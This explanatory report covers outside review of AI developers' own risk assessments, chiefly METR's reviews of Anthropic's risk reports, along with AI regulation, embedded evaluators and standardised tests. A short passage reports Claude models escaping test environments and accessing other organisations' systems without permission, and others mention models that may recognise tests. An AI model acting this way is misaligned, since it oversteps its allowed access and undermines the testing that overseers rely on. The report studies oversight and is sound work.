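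The researchers found that grades rose slightly more at independent schools and in small classes, and slightly less at sixth-form colleges. Boys' lead over girls at A level shrank a little, perhaps because teachers could not give boys credit for last-minute revision. Grades tended to rise more in subjects with more coursework. Apart from prior attainment, all the student and school characteristics together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades.

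These results make it unlikely that teachers strongly favoured a particular group, but they are little help in judging the accuracy of individual grades, since nobody sat the exams. Prior attainment predicted the teachers' grades slightly better than it had predicted exam results. Stratton and colleagues suggest that teachers' grades may be less affected by luck than exam results are, or that teachers may rely too much on earlier results and miss students who have improved. Teachers' grades would be better than exam results under the first explanation and worse under the second, but the data cannot distinguish between them.

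### Teachers instead of algorithms

When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". Teachers graded what students had shown they could do in work such as mock exams and coursework, instead of predicting their exam results. Exam boards checked samples of the evidence, but no formula adjusted the grades, and the share of top grades rose again.

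Ofqual has since advised schools to keep work that students do under exam-like conditions, such as mock exams, in case exams are cancelled again. Someone outside the school could then read the work of a student like the one ranked last in the class of 20.

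## Reviews with inside access: METR on Anthropic's risk reports

Ofqual adjusted hundreds of thousands of grades without seeing any student's work, but some outside reviewers of AI developers have had more access. Anthropic has let METR, the nonprofit that ran the programmer experiment, read private versions of its safety reports and question its staff. In autumn 2026 METR also spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data. This access let METR check how Anthropic had reached its conclusions.

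### What a risk report is

A *risk report* is a developer's own assessment of how likely its AI systems are to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, but its *Risk Report* (2026) for February covers the whole company, including its precautions and the models that only its staff use. It rates four dangers, including automated research. If AI did most of the work of improving AI, progress might become too fast for anyone to control, or give one country or company overwhelming power. Anthropic rated this risk "very low".

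METR has worked with several large AI developers on assessments of this kind. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) had unredacted access again in March, for a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work it was used for.

In October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that models acting on harmful aims of their own posed a low risk of catastrophe. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good enough.

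The terms have varied:

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report on automated research | A private supplement and answers from staff | Veto or redact | None |
| October review on misalignment | The private version of the August report | Veto or redact | None |
| November review on automated research, and METR's own assessment | The private August report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence in the assessment |

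A veto can matter even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften criticism to avoid triggering it. METR wanted future terms to allow redactions but no veto.

### A survey of 16 staff

In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to automating research, but the company's automated tests could no longer show this. The model scored near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another it scored 0.613, and only a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. A score above 0.6 did not prove that the model could do the job.

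Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether modest improvements to the software around Opus 4.6 could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic set the threshold at a probability of over 50% and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic arrived at a count of zero. Five people at first chose an answer above "unlikely", the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer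 as a no. METR thought an accurate summary would say that one person had not directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

The follow-up may have distorted the result more than the missing answer did, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. Suppose six people misread the question, and three wrongly chose a high answer while the other three wrongly chose the low one. If the company questions only the first three, it corrects their mistakes but leaves the other three, all of which understate what the model can do. This biases the result even if nobody puts pressure on staff. METR was worried about such pressure and saw no reason to think there had been much, although it had only summaries of the conversations.

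METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. The lowest one covered every probability below 50%, so the survey can't support a claim that something is very unlikely. The result would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was zero or 40%.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model reached the next level in Anthropic's safety scheme. The main question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their work accurately, given how wrong the programmers in its own experiment had been.

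Even a perfect survey would have missed part of the danger, because AI can greatly speed up research without replacing the researchers. METR gave the example of models that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose what to investigate.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. A regulator deciding at the model's release would not have had those months of public use.

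Anthropic's summaries of the survey and of its other monitoring generally matched the information it gave METR. Apart from the missing answer, METR objected mostly to Anthropic's questions and conclusions. METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey, and published a second version of the review that reflected the correction. For future surveys, it recommended including more people, using neutral wording and offering an answer such as "less than 1%". It also suggested measures that might show an acceleration earlier, such as how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were becoming more efficient.

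### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic had a new threshold that came closer to the danger METR had described. According to Cotra, who works at METR, Anthropic crosses it if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that AI doing AI research is the cause.

Anthropic intended this as an early warning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as most fearing that AI will improve AI so quickly that one year's gain equals the gain from at least 1,000 times as much computing power. Anthropic planned to complete several demanding precautions, including ambitious security projects, by the time it reached the doubling threshold, so it had more time if the figure was below 2.

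Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models the company had on 15 July. The best one, which Anthropic kept for internal use, found the causes of 62.8% of a set of difficult problems that the company had already solved. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%.

The public version of the report stated that AI was making research at Anthropic significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

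The public wording is consistent with a central estimate just under 2, but it doesn't show how close to 2 the estimate was or how uncertain it was. Suppose the best estimate was 1.9, with a typical error of 0.3 in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 37% chance that the true figure is above 2. Few people who read "not yet" would guess the chance was that high. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

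METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The private estimates support this view. So does the threshold's definition, which includes expected progress, so a company just below 2 that expected to keep speeding up could already have met it.

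### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR published its own assessment of the speed-up on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed Anthropic staff and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

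The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the newer rate, one year of progress equals almost two years at the earlier rate.

The interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for other choices in the analysis. When METR changed those choices, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

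The estimate also depends on how fast progress was before the speed-up. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If 10 was unusually slow and 13 would have been normal, progress has sped up by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.9. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025. But the newest unreleased models had kept up the faster pace, which made a lasting change more likely than a single jump.

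Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with a clear measure of success. They relied partly on evidence that the public can't see. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October.

The 80% figure matters for the threshold because Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.7. A strict reading of the threshold would require AI alone to double the rate of progress, while a looser one would require a doubling mostly due to AI. Based on METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

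METR's estimate also casts doubt on a statement in the February report. Anthropic's best estimate there, made with little confidence, was that progress had been "relatively steady" for about a year. If METR is right, progress had begun to speed up about four months before the report. Four months may have been too short for Anthropic to notice the change, since it had released few models in that time.

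### Twelve times faster at work

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own speed. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much the company's most capable internal model helped them, and the October average was about 12x. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Even if the staff were right, progress would be less than 12 times as fast. Suppose a researcher works for five days of a ten-day project and spends the other five waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, the work takes about 0.4 days, but the waiting still takes five. The whole project then takes about 5.4 days, which is only about 1.8 times as fast.

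Cotra worked in the other direction and estimated how much faster researchers would have to be for AI progress to double:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast. If the two had contributed equally before, the methods would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times.
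2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal importance, four times as much work with the same computing power yields only twice as many improvements. Two to three times as many improvements therefore need four to nine times as much work.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. After several months of faster progress, researchers might need to be about ten times as fast as without AI.

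Cotra was surprised by how close this came to the staff's figure of 12. The match is weak evidence, though, because the result depends heavily on the second step. If researchers' work mattered twice as much as computing power for experiments, that step would give a factor of about three to five instead of four to nine.

The amount of code is another separate measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day between April and June 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

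A regulator that receives such figures needs to know what staff were asked. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised Anthropic for publishing a survey result without saying what the question was or how long people spent answering it. The wording matters because people can report a much larger gain in speed than in value, as technical workers did in METR's survey.

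### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful in reaching them. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help rival developers speed up. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of it was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

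The redactions leave large gaps in the argument. Cotra points out that they cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, they also cover METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow research down again.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their AI research. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing such a guide could increase the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't judge how much of the hidden material would help a rival. METR wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

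The full evidence might not have settled the argument either. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

METR can test released models itself, but it had to rely on Anthropic's records for the unreleased ones and for the company's use of AI. In Gujarat, by contrast, the engineering colleges went to the factories and measured the pollution again. The faults METR found were mostly in how Anthropic had designed its survey, interpreted the results and worded its conclusions. It was less able to find faults in the data, because a reviewer might never know if a developer left bad results out of the files it handed over.

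There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it gave METR more access than METR expected. But Anthropic chose to give this access, and a developer with more to hide might refuse, so these reviews are weak evidence of how accurate other companies' reports are. Although METR takes no payment, it has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic because it needs the company's permission for the next review. It still publicly criticised both of Anthropic's reports on automated research.

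### A threshold met in advance

Shortly before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

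A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers only that model, while the prospectus also covers progress that Anthropic expects to make.

The announcement does not prove that the August report was wrong, since Anthropic could have expected less in the summer than it did in November. It also doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind, because Anthropic had already said that it was close. A predicted grade can be checked against an exam result, but later events may not settle whether the August report was right, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic's research would have gone without AI.

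A regulator could have avoided much of this dispute by requiring Anthropic to publish its central estimate, a range and the probability that the true figure was above 2. Readers would then have learned in August, rather than November, how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

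## How AI rules divide assessment between developers and outsiders

METR could read Anthropic's private reports only because Anthropic agreed. Lawmakers now require some disclosure from every large AI developer, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House they would hire outsiders to check their safety controls. The table shows how far each set of rules goes beyond accepting the developer's word.

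| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the developer documents | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Tests and risk assessments, for the AI Office | External evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can also run its own tests |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new model, both public | No required audit |
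| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No required audit |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | A timetable for safety controls | An auditor hired by the developer |

### What the laws require

Only the EU's rules let a public body replace a developer's assessment with its own. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

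The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if the developer's information is insufficient or if the Office wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

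Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while so few organisations can do these evaluations.

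California's SB 53 requires developers to document their assessments but doesn't require anyone to check them. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. With each new frontier model, such a company must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to use any. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

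The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not reasonable mistakes made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company of that size. If a false statement let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $20 million, the fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out, though damage to the company's reputation might.

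New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the developers, but they will still do the measuring themselves.

### An auditor by New Year's Eve

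The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) calls for four layers of control at each company: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties.

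It also had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The first auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a standard to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

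Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who can offer them. But the Gujarat experiment supports the complaint, because the plants there also chose and paid their own auditors. The accord requires none of the changes that made those auditors more honest, such as random assignment, payment from a central fund and repeat measurements.

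### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have gone further than the accord and let evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. The six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR had asked for this combination after its earlier reviews.

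A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have published details of their terms, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
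| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Publication | Redactions but no veto | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work | Redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. This restriction is important because outsiders have no other way to learn about such models. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings, and Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

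Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge but welcomes its choice of assessors.

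OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a risk estimate was too low, since readers may be relying on the estimate in the meantime.

Voluntary access can also leave gaps that readers can't see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and private information about how they used and monitored those models. None of the companies had the right to approve the final report, but any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. If ten companies joined such a scheme and the two with the worst findings left, readers would see eight fairly good results and might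 never hear about the other two.

METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that in some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

### How independent was the Mythos 5.1 review?

In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR took no payment. Its evidence came mainly from Anthropic and included the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

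Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model then cited "external testing" by METR as consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated research was low. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both assessments relied largely on the same data. If a faulty tool had lowered many of the 212 scores, Anthropic and METR would probably both have underestimated the model.

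The card also contains METR's summary, which explains where the evidence came from, so a careful reader could allow for this unless they read only the card's executive summary. Anthropic had the same right to edit METR's (2026) November summary for Mythos 5.2, although METR had made its observations in September, before the embedded team's new terms.

### Leave it to the developers

According to Mascellino, President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance also favours working with the companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

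A good technical reason to defer to developers is that they know how to bring out a model's abilities, a skill called *elicitation*. They have spent months learning which instructions and tools suit their model, and an outsider with two weeks may miss some of its abilities and conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. After a short evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in 2025, METR expected more elicitation to raise its scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

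A developer may be able to get a high score on a test of dangerous abilities but not want one. Developers have also made mistakes when running tests. Mascellino notes four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A regulator could get much of the benefit of a developer's skill by requiring the developer to share its elicitation methods with an outside tester.

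### Give every model the same test

In 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in standardised tests run by the Department of Energy. Standard tests make results comparable. For example, one company might report that its model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks in a single attempt, while another reports 60% with ten attempts per task. If all the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the second model would solve only about 9% in a single attempt, making it much weaker at hacking than the first despite its higher published score.

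Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, makes a related point in the EconoTimes report, that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. (Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about becoming one of its evaluators.)

The US government already tests some models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). PPC Land reported that an executive order in June set a 30-day period for government review before release, down from 90 days in a draft that industry resisted. But the government has not published its rulebook, and critics warn that it may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start (Nolan, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them,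 but that doesn't justify hiding the scoring rules or how officials use the results.

Even a perfect standard test covers only the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks can arise inside the company long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A tester who receives the finished model two weeks before launch can't check any of this.

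### Put examiners inside

Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company, which would also give Apollo more work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared such evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that they have a clear way to escalate concerns. It also recommends that they start by assessing how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned.

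Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank can't shut out its supervisor. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

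The objection that METR lacks authority is the harder one to answer, because METR could hire more people or move offices but can't give itself legal powers. A law could grant them, but that wouldn't guarantee success. German bank supervisors had legal powers and still approved risk models that turned out to be biased. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

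### What a statistical correction would need

A formula for correcting developers' own estimates would save a regulator much of this work, but the data to build one don't exist for most AI risks.

The correction formula needs many pairs of a developer's estimate and the actual result. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. Even if each had come with a numerical estimate from the developer, 15 pairs would be very few, and several would come from the same company and share its bias. Developers also often express risk in words. Even if a regulator knew that Anthropic was too optimistic, it could not calculate how much to adjust a risk rating of "very low".

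Statistical correction needs a stable target, but the questions developers assess can change within months. In February 2026 Anthropic asked whether its best model could replace an entry-level researcher. By August it was asking whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. A developer's errors on the first question reveal little about its likely errors on the second. The models change too, and a correction based on models that can't recognise a test may fail for models that can.

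**Tests that still distinguish between models.** METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved so many of the tasks that few remained to show its limits.

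The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart showed, the interval covers about 15 months of progress. Two models that attempt the same tasks share some of this uncertainty, so METR can rank them more reliably than it can measure either one. But a formula for correcting developers' estimates requires the measurements.

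By June the problem was worse. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. Suppose a developer reports a time horizon of 40 hours for each of two models, but the true figures are 40 and 80. If the longest test task takes 20 hours, the tester can record only "more than 20" for both models, so the data would not show that the developer underestimated the second by half.

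In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people.

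Tasks like these leave models plenty of room to improve, but no computer can check the answers, so METR's staff had to judge the evaluations that the models designed, much as central reviewers judge scans in a cancer trial. If a developer's estimate disagrees with a score based on human judgment, either could be wrong.

A regulator could start with claims it can check within months. If the six companies that signed the accord each forecast their next model's scores every quarter, the regulator would collect 24 forecasts a year for each test. These would provide less information than 24 independent forecasts, because the companies' errors would be correlated. The regulator would also have to replace its tests before the best models solved nearly everything in them.
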